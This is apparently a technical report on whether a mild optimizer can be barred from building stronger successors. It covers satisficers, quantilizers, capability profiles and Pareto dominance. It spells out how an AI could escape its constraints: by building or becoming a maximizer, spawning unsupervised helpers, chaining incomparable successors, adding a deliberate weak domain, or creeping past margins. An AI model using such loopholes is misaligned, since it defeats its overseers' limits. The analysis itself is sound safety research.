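# Defining a "Stronger Successor" When AI Capability Has Many Dimensions

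## Why a mild optimizer might be forbidden to build stronger systems

In AI safety research, a mild optimizer is an agent that pursues its goal without searching for the most extreme way of achieving it. The idea responds to an old worry that a powerful system told to maximize some quantity may find a plan that scores very well but that nobody wanted. A mild optimizer would not look for such a plan, but it could still bring one about by building another system that does. One proposed safeguard is to forbid the agent to build anything more capable than itself. "More capable" is hard to define because one system may be better at chemistry and another at persuasion, with neither plainly ahead overall. Candidate definitions compare the two systems domain by domain, reduce each system's capability to a single number, or measure what each can bring about. Another approach is to limit resources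 instead of capability.

### Painting one car pink

The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an article on the forum LessWrong, in which someone asks an AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A system that optimizes hard keeps looking for ways to improve its score in the twentieth decimal place, and may end up covering galaxies with pink cars. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe the aim as a system that achieves its goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever but not maximally clever. They add that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they were weak, and that it becomes harder to rely on this kind of mildness as systems improve.

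Capping an agent's utility does not make it a mild optimizer. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The agent can never be completely certain that the first car is pink, and it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with a 0.999 probability. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars raises the probability by one part in a billion, a maximizer of this utility function will do it.

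A satisficer, which seems the obvious repair, accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95. That includes painting the car and going home, but also any other plan that reaches the threshold, however extreme. Taylor et al. imagine a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would satisfy the instruction.

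### How a satisficer comes to build a maximizer

"Build a maximizer" is another plan that passes. The argument goes back to Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, and rests on an inequality. Write U for the utility function and E for expected value:

E[U, given an agent that maximizes U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

At each decision, a maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a different one and does worse as a result. (Armstrong sets aside the case where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.) So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let that agent carry out the strategy. This may be easier for a system that can edit itself.

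A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down for 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will take the 10, which raises her expected total to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 and meets the target.

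Other readers objected that when staying a satisficer also meets the threshold, the agent is indifferent, and its choice depends on how its designers break ties. They are right, and the "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore too strong as a general claim. One reader noted that Sally could also settle her whole strategy before the toss, including refusing the 9, and skip the rewrite. Armstrong agreed and concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations.

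The safety worry still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that a satisficer has no reason to refuse to become a maximizer. *Other-izing*, from the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, argues that an agent that approves any policy reaching a threshold θ will approve becoming a maximizer if it expects the maximizer to reach θ. The agent doesn't have to change itself, either. Another comment on Armstrong's post notes that an easy way to satisfice is often to build a maximizing helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needed.

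An agent is *reflectively consistent* in a trait if it approves of building agents that share the trait, and *reflectively stable* if it approves of building only such agents. LessWrong's *Reflective stability* applies this test both to building a successor and to modifying one's own code. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because another satisficer is usually good enough for its purposes, but it is not reflectively stable because a maximizer is good enough too. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because a successor with some other goal would make fewer paperclips. If an agent's mildness is consistent but not stable, it lasts only until the agent finds a reason, or just an opportunity, to build something that isn't mild.

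### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Several designs aim to be more robust. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that fulfil goals stated as constraints and have no objective to maximize. The design with the cleanest mathematical guarantee is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI. It picks at random from the best fraction q of actions, with each action weighted by a trusted probability distribution called the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

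To state this exactly, let U(a) be the expected utility of action a, let D(a) be its probability under the base distribution, and let q be a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Rank the actions by U and work down from the best, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches q. Call the action at which this happens t. In the form that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives, the quantilizer then chooses each action with probability Q(a):

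- Q(a) = D(a)/q for every action that ranks above t
- Q(t) = whatever probability is left over
- Q(a) = 0 for every action that ranks below t

The quantilizer reproduces the base distribution when q = 1. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows.

The guarantee follows from one fact: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For the actions above t this is true by definition. For t itself, note that t and the actions above it together have a base probability of at least q. Divide by q, and D(t)/q plus the probabilities of the higher actions comes to at least 1, so D(t)/q is at least the leftover that t receives. Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now take any cost function c that is never negative, and sum over all actions:

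expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

The designers do not need to know what c is. If they leave a harm out of the utility function, a 0.1-quantilizer causes on average at most ten times as much of it as the base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. Taylor also showed that quantilizing gets the most expected utility of any strategy that limits expected harm in this way.

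Here is the pink car again, with invented numbers.

| Action | Expected utility | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a maximizer and give it the job | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Apply two coats and inspect the result | 0.98 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Send the car to a body shop | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply one quick coat | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

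Suppose building the maximizer causes 1,000 units of harm and the other actions cause none. The expected harm is 1 under the base distribution, 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for the 0.01-quantilizer, so the bound is tight in this example. A maximizer always takes the top row and causes the full 1,000 units of harm, as does a 0.001-quantilizer. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may take any of the top three rows, and its definition doesn't specify which.

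The bound requires that costs are never negative. Carey shows that quantilizing guarantees nothing if the things missing from the utility function can be good as well as bad, without limit in either direction. The bound also covers only a single draw. If an agent quantilizes afresh at every step, the factor 1/q can compound with each step, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

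Experiments with quantilizers have had mixed results. Carey tested them on three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball), each with a proxy score that differed from the true one. Agents trained to maximize the proxy did well on it but badly on the true score, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, the 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that satisficers and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, which significantly reduces performance, and that their benefits are unlikely to justify the loss. If that is right, it also makes the successor problem worse, because the more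 performance an agent loses by being mild, the higher it will rank plans that hand the job to a system that isn't mild.

*Mild optimization* describes the quantilizer as progress toward reflective stability, because it is less ready than a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer or to build one. In MIRI's version of the claim, a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if such delegation counts as bizarre, meaning that it is rare under the base distribution.

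A standard objection to agents that randomize is that they would gain by editing the randomness out, since a mixture of options can never have a higher expected utility than the best option in it. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a later mathematical essay, answers this with an agent that assumes its own utility function is corrupted in some unknown way, but that the corruption is small on average under the base distribution. If the agent plans for the worst case under that assumption, quantilizing is its best policy. The essay also proves that, given a particular way of updating on observations, the agent never expects to do better by switching to another objective. This update is demanding because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. The theorem covers only the agent's own objective. Setting up a separate maximizer is an action like any other,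 and the only protection against it is still the base distribution.

### The rule

So neither design makes it certain that a mild optimizer will leave hard optimizers unbuilt, and one response is to forbid the step outright:

*Do not build a successor stronger than yourself.*

Armstrong's post treats satisficers as potentially as dangerous as maximizers unless they have "exceedingly well programmed criteria" against the manoeuvre. A comment below the post calls coding such a ban "very tricky". Taylor et al. explain how a reliable ban would help. If designers could count on a system not to modify itself or outsource its computation to the physical world, they might tune its capabilities until its results are just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start to maximize.

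It may seem odd that the rule mentions strength at all, when the danger is hard optimization. But a ban on maximizers needs a test for maximizing, and Taylor et al. remark that it is not yet clear how to measure optimization. Maximizing can also hide in small places. *Mild optimization* points out that at many steps in an agent's thinking it is as easy to take the highest-ranking option as to take a random high-ranking one. Capability is more tractable, at least on the face of it: people set systems tasks and score the results. (Rules that leave strength out, such as a demand that every successor be mild too, are a separate option.)

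Strength is only a loose proxy, though, for what the rule is meant to prevent. A mild builder could copy itself and remove the mildness from the copy, leaving its knowledge and skills the same. By Armstrong's inequality, the copy does at least as well at U as the builder, but the two could tie, and a test of what each system *can* do, rather than what it does when left alone, might find no difference between them. Whether the rule forbids this copy depends on how "stronger" is defined. The same is true in far more ordinary cases, such as a chess program that beats its builder at chess and can do nothing else.

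### What counts as building a successor

"Build" and "successor" are also unclear, but we can stipulate their meanings once we have seen from a few cases where the problems are. The "builder" is the agent to which the rule applies.

*Mild optimization* treats a builder installing a thermostat as a hard case. A thermostat forces one part of the world towards a particular temperature, and if that does not count as added optimization, then all sorts of other devices that fall short of a full agent will not count either. It is safer to count the thermostat as a successor. If it is harmless, the reason should be that it is weak, not that it falls outside the definition.

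Next, the builder fine-tunes a language model that some company has released, training it further on a few thousand examples. Nearly all of the model's ability comes from the company's work, but the rule is there to control what ends up running, regardless of who did most of the work. Modifying a system must therefore count as building, and so must starting up an existing one unchanged. The builder may also fine-tune itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats an agent that learns over time, an agent that improves itself and an agent that makes a powerful tool as facing versions of one problem, because an agent inside the world is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it and has no clean boundary. A builder that rewrites itself thus produces a successor, which is compared with the builder as it was before the change.

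The third case is a human programmer whom the builder hires. She may well be more capable than the builder, but the builder did not make her. If hiring her broke the rule, the builder could not ask for help from anyone cleverer than itself, possibly including the people who supervise it. People therefore do not count as successors, but the software they write for the builder can. If the builder pays the programmer to write a maximizer, the maximizer has to count, or the builder could get around the rule by hiring someone.

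Given these cases, this report defines a *successor* as any artificial system that the builder creates, modifies or sets running, whether or not it replaces the builder. To *build* is to do any of those things, either directly or by getting someone else to do them. Unintentional building counts too, because a maximizer built by accident is no milder than one built deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent which searches a rich enough space of possibilities may create other agents by accident.

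Under definitions this broad, a spreadsheet macro or a script that renames files counts as a successor, and a busy builder might produce dozens of them in an afternoon. A rule against building stronger successors is tolerable only if "stronger" is defined so that the rule permits nearly all of these programs and still forbids the maximizer.

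## Capability profiles and why some systems cannot be ranked

To tell whether a successor is stronger than its builder, we need to score both on the same tasks. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers give a general way to do this in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. Given a family of agents and a family of environments, their score function S assigns each agent X and environment e a real number S(X, e) that measures how well X performs in e. An environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets a response from, such as a chess opponent, a chemistry exam or a company's computer network. They remark that the agent that does best in one environment will generally "fail miserably" in another.

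There are far too many environments to list a score for each, so we group them into domains. A *domain* is a class of tasks on which we can score systems on one scale. Number the domains from 1 to n, and let Sᵢ(X) be X's average score over the tasks in domain i. The *capability profile* of X is the list

(S₁(X), S₂(X), …, Sₙ(X))

### Choices behind a profile

Whoever draws up the profile decides how finely to divide the domains. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 separate abilities within mathematics for 41 language models, then used 27 abilities for physics and 58 for chemistry. They argue that a single aggregate score hides the variation between such abilities.

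Some tasks do not fit on one scale. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) describes three agents that compete in pairs, where agent 1 beats agent 2, agent 2 beats agent 3, and agent 3 beats agent 1, so no ranking of the three is consistent with the results. A game like this can still serve as a domain if every system plays the same fixed set of opponents and we record each system's average result.

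Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that an agent's performance generally does not carry over to a new context, and that intelligence therefore belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They conclude that comparing agents from different niches is "at best challenging and at worst incoherent". The performance of AI systems plainly does depend on context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results on small abstract games without instructions. At the same effort setting, OpenAI's model scored 54.8% when the software around it let it carry forward notes it selected, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

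A profile therefore has to describe a model together with its software and tools, under stated conditions. But Barack and Jaegle's conclusion is too strong for our purposes. If two systems attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, we can compare their scores in each domain. The difficulty is combining those comparisons into an overall one.

### Dominance and incomparability

One system is clearly ahead of another if it is behind in nothing. Formally, X *dominates* Y if

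- Sᵢ(X) ≥ Sᵢ(Y) for every domain i, and
- Sᵢ(X) > Sᵢ(Y) for at least one domain i.

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the same definition under its usual name, Pareto dominance. It covers optimization with several conflicting goals, such as buying a car that is both good and cheap.

If neither system dominates the other, either their profiles are identical or each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. In the second case, they are *incomparable*. Identical profiles matter here because a mild builder and a copy of it without the mildness may have the same profile.

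Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each domain, so it doesn't matter whether equal steps on a scale are equal steps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that they need not be. Someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. We can stretch or squeeze any of the scales, and as long as higher scores stay higher, the same systems will dominate the same others.

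### Five example systems

The made-up systems below are test cases for every definition of "stronger". Each system is scored from 0 to 100 in four domains, and system A is the builder.

| System | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Dominates | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (builder) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | E | C, D |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | A, E | C, D |
| C | 99 | 20 | 20 | 20 | none | A, B, D, E |
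| D | 95 | 95 | 95 | 55 | E | A, B, C |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | none | C |

B is a slightly better version of the builder and E a slightly worse one. C is a specialist whose score of 99 in domain 1 makes it incomparable with every other system, even E. D beats the builder by 35 points in three domains but trails it by 5 in the fourth, so it doesn't dominate the builder, although most people would call it much stronger. The domains have no names because the definition doesn't use them, so C's profile would look the same whether domain 1 was chess or breaking into computers.

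Of the ten possible pairs, four are comparable (A and B, A and E, B and E, D and E) and six are not.

In a ranking, any two systems either tie or one is higher than the other. Mathematicians call a ranking without ties a total order. Dominance is only a *partial order*, because it leaves some pairs of systems unranked. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z, and dominance can never form a cycle like the one among the three competing agents above.

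Treating incomparable systems as equally strong would turn the partial order into a ranking with ties, but it leads to a contradiction. In the example, A is incomparable with C, and C is incomparable with B, so A and B would have to be equally strong. Yet B is stronger than A in every domain.

We could instead force the five systems into a ranking that respects every case of dominance. E must come below A, B and D, and A must come below B. D can go above both A and B, between them or below both, which gives three orders, and C can go in any of five places in each. So 15 rankings agree with the profiles, and C is first in some and last in others. The scores alone give no reason to prefer any one of these rankings, so choosing one takes a further judgment, for instance about how much each domain matters.

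### How often one system dominates another

The proportion of comparable pairs among invented systems means nothing. To see what to expect in general, suppose we draw two systems, X and Y, at random from the same population, that scores in different domains are independent, and that X and Y never tie in any domain.

In any one domain, X is ahead with probability ½. It is therefore ahead in all n domains with probability

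½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ⁿ

Y dominates X with the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. The two events cannot both happen, so the pair is comparable with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 12.5% for four domains and about 0.2% for ten. Allmendinger and colleagues derive the same formula. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) describes the underlying model, which combines several independent random rankings, as a random k-dimensional partial order.

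Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial problems in which each candidate solution was scored on several goals, then counted the candidates that no other candidate dominated. With two goals, less than 5% of candidates were undominated. The share rose to about half with seven goals and more than 99% with twenty.

Independence is a poor assumption for AI systems, though. A system with more training or better methods tends to be ahead in many domains, and benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Correlation makes comparable pairs more common, because a system that is ahead in one domain is more likely to be ahead in others. If all the domains are perfectly correlated, every pair is comparable.

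For anything in between, we need a model of the scores. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution, with correlation ρ between any two domains. Subtract Y's profile from X's. The n differences are also normally distributed, with mean zero and the same correlation ρ, and X dominates Y when all of them are positive. For two domains, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, quote an exact formula:

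P(both differences positive) = ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π

Doubling this gives the probability that the pair is comparable. It is 50% when ρ = 0, 67% when ρ = ½ and 100% when ρ = 1. It falls below 50% when ρ is negative, which might happen if systems had to give up skill in one domain to gain it in the other.

When ρ = ½, a pair of systems is comparable with probability 2/(n + 1) for any number of domains n. To show this, let W₀, W₁, …, Wₙ be independent draws from the same normal distribution, and let the difference in domain i be Wᵢ − W₀. Any two differences share the term W₀, so their correlation is ½. The differences are all positive when W₀ is the smallest of the n + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(n + 1) because each draw is equally likely to be the smallest. They are all negative when W₀ is the largest, which has the same probability, and adding the two gives 2/(n + 1).

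| Number of domains | Comparable pairs, independent domains | Comparable pairs, correlation ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 35 | about 1 in 17 billion | 5.6% |

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on ρ being ½. Slepian's inequality, which *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses for an unrelated purpose, implies that raising any of the correlations between such variables can only raise the probability that all of them are positive. Pinasco and colleagues show that for a fixed positive ρ, this probability falls roughly as n^(1 − 1/ρ) as the number of domains n grows, which is much slower than halving with each new domain.

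The share of pairs in which one system dominates the other still falls as domains are added. Adding a domain can never make an incomparable pair comparable, because each system keeps the domain in which it was ahead. Splitting a domain in two can't either, because a system with the higher average over the whole domain must have the higher average in at least one of the parts. Someone who divides mathematics into 35 abilities will therefore find fewer cases of dominance among the same systems than someone who treats it as one domain. All these figures are for pairs drawn at random, but a builder chooses what to build.

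### Measured profiles of AI models and people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, found that it could not rank some AI models against people when it tried to put both on one scale of capability. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single number per test-taker cannot reproduce both orderings. The group left benchmarks that people find easy out of its one-dimensional scale. In September 2026 it published a statistical model with four numbers per test-taker.

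In this model, every test-taker has four abilities, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a positive weight for each ability. The model multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with the difficulty. An S-shaped curve then converts this comparison into a predicted score between chance level and 1. Because all the weights are positive, a test-taker who is at least as strong as another in all four abilities has an expected score at least as high on every benchmark. But a test-taker can have expected scores at least as high on every benchmark while being weaker in one ability, because strength in another can make up for it.

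The test-takers are AI models and nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of domain experts. Models have separate entries for different settings of how long they think. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many pairs of test-takers may share few or no benchmarks, so the profiles are largely estimates.

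With so little data, repeated runs of the model produced different sets of abilities. To get consistent results, the group had to add two assumptions. One was a mild expectation that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the release before. The other was a fixed partial order, as defined above, of the human tiers. For example, a domain expert is assumed to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The group left some tiers unordered where no ranking was obvious, such as a top individual performer and a committee of experts.

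The group named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- *Fluid intelligence*: abstract puzzles, including the ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks.
- *Scientific knowledge and reasoning*: mainly hard questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics.
- *Agentic capabilities*: long practical tasks, such as software engineering and freelance work.
- *Legacy QA*: older question-answering tests that most models had nearly mastered by 2024.

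The four-ability model predicted held-out scores far better than a one-number version. This is good evidence that profiles contain information missing from a single number, although the exact abilities depend on the added assumptions.

On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the leading AI models ranked above every human tier, with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 0.809 and domain experts scored 0.433. The group cautions that scores on such tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do science. On fluid intelligence, the leading models had probably passed the average person and matched skilled generalists, but human experts were still ahead. Four of the ten runs placed the models below even the average person. On these estimates, a leading AI model and a human expert were incomparable, because each was ahead on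 a different dimension. People also ranked higher on legacy QA, but that result is weak evidence because nobody had run the most typical of those tests on the leading models.

The finding about fluid intelligence describes the summer of 2026 and may not hold for long. The group projected that AI models would reach the level of domain experts on this ability by spring 2027. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which is newer than the benchmarks that define the ability. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported that a system built on an open model and running on four modest graphics processors scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. The average person scores 60% on that benchmark, and a panel of people scores close to 100%.

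## Comparing builder and successor domain by domain

Dominance gives two ways to define "stronger" in the rule against building stronger successors. Let A be the builder, X a successor, and Sᵢ a system's score in domain i.

- The *every-domain rule* forbids X if X dominates A, so X must be behind in no domain and ahead in at least one.
- The *any-domain rule* forbids X if Sᵢ(X) > Sᵢ(A) for at least one domain i.

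The builder in the running example scores 60 in all four domains, so the rules treat the other systems as follows.

| Successor | Profile | Every-domain rule | Any-domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (70, 70, 70, 70) | forbids | forbids |
| C | (99, 20, 20, 20) | permits | forbids |
| D | (95, 95, 95, 55) | permits | forbids |
| E | (50, 50, 50, 50) | permits | permits |

The any-domain rule forbids every successor that the every-domain rule forbids. It also forbids those that are incomparable with the builder, meaning ahead in some domains and behind in others. When there are many domains, most successors are incomparable with the builder. Suppose there are ten domains with a correlation of ½ between them, and the builder and successor are drawn at random. One system is then ahead in all ten domains in 2/11 of pairs, and it is equally likely to be the builder or the successor. So the every-domain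 rule forbids about 9% of successors and the any-domain rule about 91%.

Both rules permit a successor with exactly the builder's profile, such as a copy without the mildness that scores the same.

### What the every-domain rule leaves out

D passes because it trails the builder by 5 points in one domain, and it would still pass if its other scores rose to 100. A builder could also create such a weakness deliberately by taking a system that scores 95 in every domain and adding a few lines of code that garble its answers in domain 4.

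The rule also permits every narrow specialist. C scores below the builder outside domain 1, so it passes however good it becomes in that domain. This is harmless if domain 1 is chess, but Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an AI that might gain a decisive advantage, whatever its level at everything else, by predicting how proteins fold, designing new ones and going on to build molecular machinery. A *gap* is a set of dangerous successors that a definition of "stronger" fails to cover. The rule's definition misses both dangerous specialists and broadly stronger systems with one weak domain.

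Some definitions of superintelligence also require superiority in every domain. Arbital defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans on every cognitive problem. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. A strict definition suits a milestone because it reduces the risk of announcing it too early. But a prohibition on stronger successors permits more systems under a strict definition, because fewer of them count as stronger.

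A defender of the every-domain rule can reply that its verdicts are hard to dispute. If B is stronger than A under the rule, anyone will agree that it is, however they weigh the domains. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats environments as voters on which of two agents is more intelligent, and requires that a unanimous vote decide the result. If domains are the voters, the every-domain rule forbids a successor only when none votes for the builder and at least one votes for the successor.

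The defender can add that lopsided systems are rare. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated profiles for several AI systems, including two of Google's Gemini 3 models, across eight groups of abilities. The profiles had broadly similar shapes and differed mainly in overall level. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and action planning was among the weakest. If successors follow this pattern, most of the stronger ones will resemble B. But no one had a reason to make those systems weak at anything, whereas the every-domain rule creates one by permitting a strong successor if it has a weak domain.

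The defender may say that specialists are not the real danger. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for preventing AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, while developing powerful tools that lack this combination. On this view, permitting C is a merit of the rule. But this does not justify permitting D, which is nearly as broad as the builder and much better at most things.

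### A chain of permitted steps

More trouble arises when successors build successors of their own. Suppose the every-domain rule compares each system with its immediate parent, and consider this line of descent:

- A: (60, 60, 60, 60)
- F: (90, 90, 50, 50)
- G: (80, 80, 80, 80)

F doesn't dominate A, because it scores 10 points lower in domains 3 and 4. G doesn't dominate F, because it scores 10 points lower in domains 1 and 2. The rule therefore permits A to build F and F to build G. Yet G scores 20 points above A in every domain, so the rule would have forbidden A to build G directly.

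The chain works because incomparability isn't transitive. A is incomparable with F, and F with G, but this doesn't determine how A compares with G. The jump can be much larger. If A builds C, which scores 99 in domain 1, C is then allowed to build any system that scores below 99 in that domain, such as (98, 98, 98, 98). C might lack the skill, but it might have it if domain 1 is the design of AI systems.

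Building includes getting someone else to build, so if A tells F to build G, A has also built G and broken the rule. The loophole remains if F builds G on its own initiative, or if A rewrites itself twice, because A has already become F by the second rewrite.

Counting domains instead of requiring all of them doesn't help. A rule that forbids a successor from beating its parent in more than half the domains catches D, but it still allows the chain from A to F to G, because each step gains in only two of the four domains. Alexander points to a general obstacle, Arrow's impossibility theorem. With finitely many voters, any method of combining their rankings that meets two modest conditions must let a single voter decide everything. The conditions are that the method respects unanimous votes and that its ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.

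The same kind of chain appears in optimization, where it leads to a worse result instead of a stronger one. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023) studies programs that search for solutions to problems with several goals and store the best ones in an archive of limited size. In one example, a new solution y replaces x because neither dominates the other and y is less like the rest of the archive. Then z replaces y for the same reason. But x dominates z, so two reasonable replacements have made the archive worse. One remedy is to reject any new solution that is dominated by one discarded earlier.

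*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a similar remedy for agents that have no settled preference between some of their options. Such an agent might make trades that leave it with something worse than it started with. The essay proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down, and proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its own preferences.

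### Keeping the original builder as the baseline

The corresponding fix for successors is to compare every system in the line with the original builder, A. F still passes, but G and (98, 98, 98, 98) fail because they dominate A. A chain of any length can then reach only systems that A could have built in one step. The fix does not exclude any of those systems, so C, D and (100, 100, 100, 59) would pass at any step.

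A fixed baseline works only if each successor also follows the rule and keeps using A's scores as the baseline instead of its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the related problem of how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help with certain uses of AI against other countries. A system could comply and still help develop a successor that does not. The paper suggests that each system refuse to help create another unless the new one carries the same guarantee. It warns that steering one system's behaviour reliably is already difficult, and that doing so across many generations is presumably harder. Making a rule permanent would also mean suppressing people's ability to change a system's goals, which they may need if they have made a mistake.

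The original scores must also remain usable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) shows that rankings and dominance are well defined only among measurements from the same evaluation context. If the tests change between A and its tenth successor, A's original scores can't serve as a baseline. The simplest solution is to keep a working copy of A and run it on the same tests as each new system.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards, uses a fixed baseline for some thresholds. One concerns how much a model helps a novice create a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Another compares a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with their 2024 baseline. But under a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless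 there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If that means an increase over the immediate parent, many small increases could add up to a large one without any of them triggering additional measures.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts disagreed about the policy changes. If a successor rule had a similar exception, its baseline would rise as others built more capable systems, and the builder could raise it by helping them.

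### Margins, and how small gains add up

The any-domain rule, as stated, has no chain problem, because each successor scores no higher than its parent in any domain, so nothing in the line scores higher than A. But test scores are noisy, and the rule would forbid a successor that scored a tenth of a point above its parent in one domain. The natural fix is to add a tolerance margin of g points, so that the rule forbids X only if Sᵢ(X) > Sᵢ(parent) + g in some domain.

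With g = 2, a line of successors that starts at 60 in every domain can reach 62, then 64. It can match B after five steps and score 100 in every domain after twenty. In general, k steps can raise a score by at most k × g points. If we measure the margin from A instead of from the latest parent, no system in the line can score above 62.

The same thing happens whenever steps are too small to notice. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. Likewise, even if no successor is noticeably stronger than its parent, a successor several generations later may be noticeably stronger than the original builder.

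In medicine, for example, a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, small losses can accumulate, which researchers call bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* models four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Poor trials make this accumulation more likely. If 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike.

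A stricter margin slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that regulators typically aim to preserve at least half the existing drug's effect. Two such steps could leave a quarter of the original effect, and three could leave an eighth. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends anchoring the margin at least partly to a fixed baseline, the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo.

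*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a parallel result in learning theory for agents that modify themselves. In the paper, "capacity" means how rich a set of patterns a learner can fit, which is not the same as capability. A standard guarantee of learning from a finite amount of data survives self-modification if and only if a single bound on capacity holds for every version the agent could reach. Limiting the size of each change doesn't provide such a bound.

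Even a fixed limit applies only to measured scores. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines procedures that accept or reject an agent's proposed changes to itself. In the general case, no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. A finite set of tests makes the decision possible, but repeated changes can then raise the test score while the true score falls. A ban on improvements can fail in the opposite way, with true ability rising while test scores stay level.

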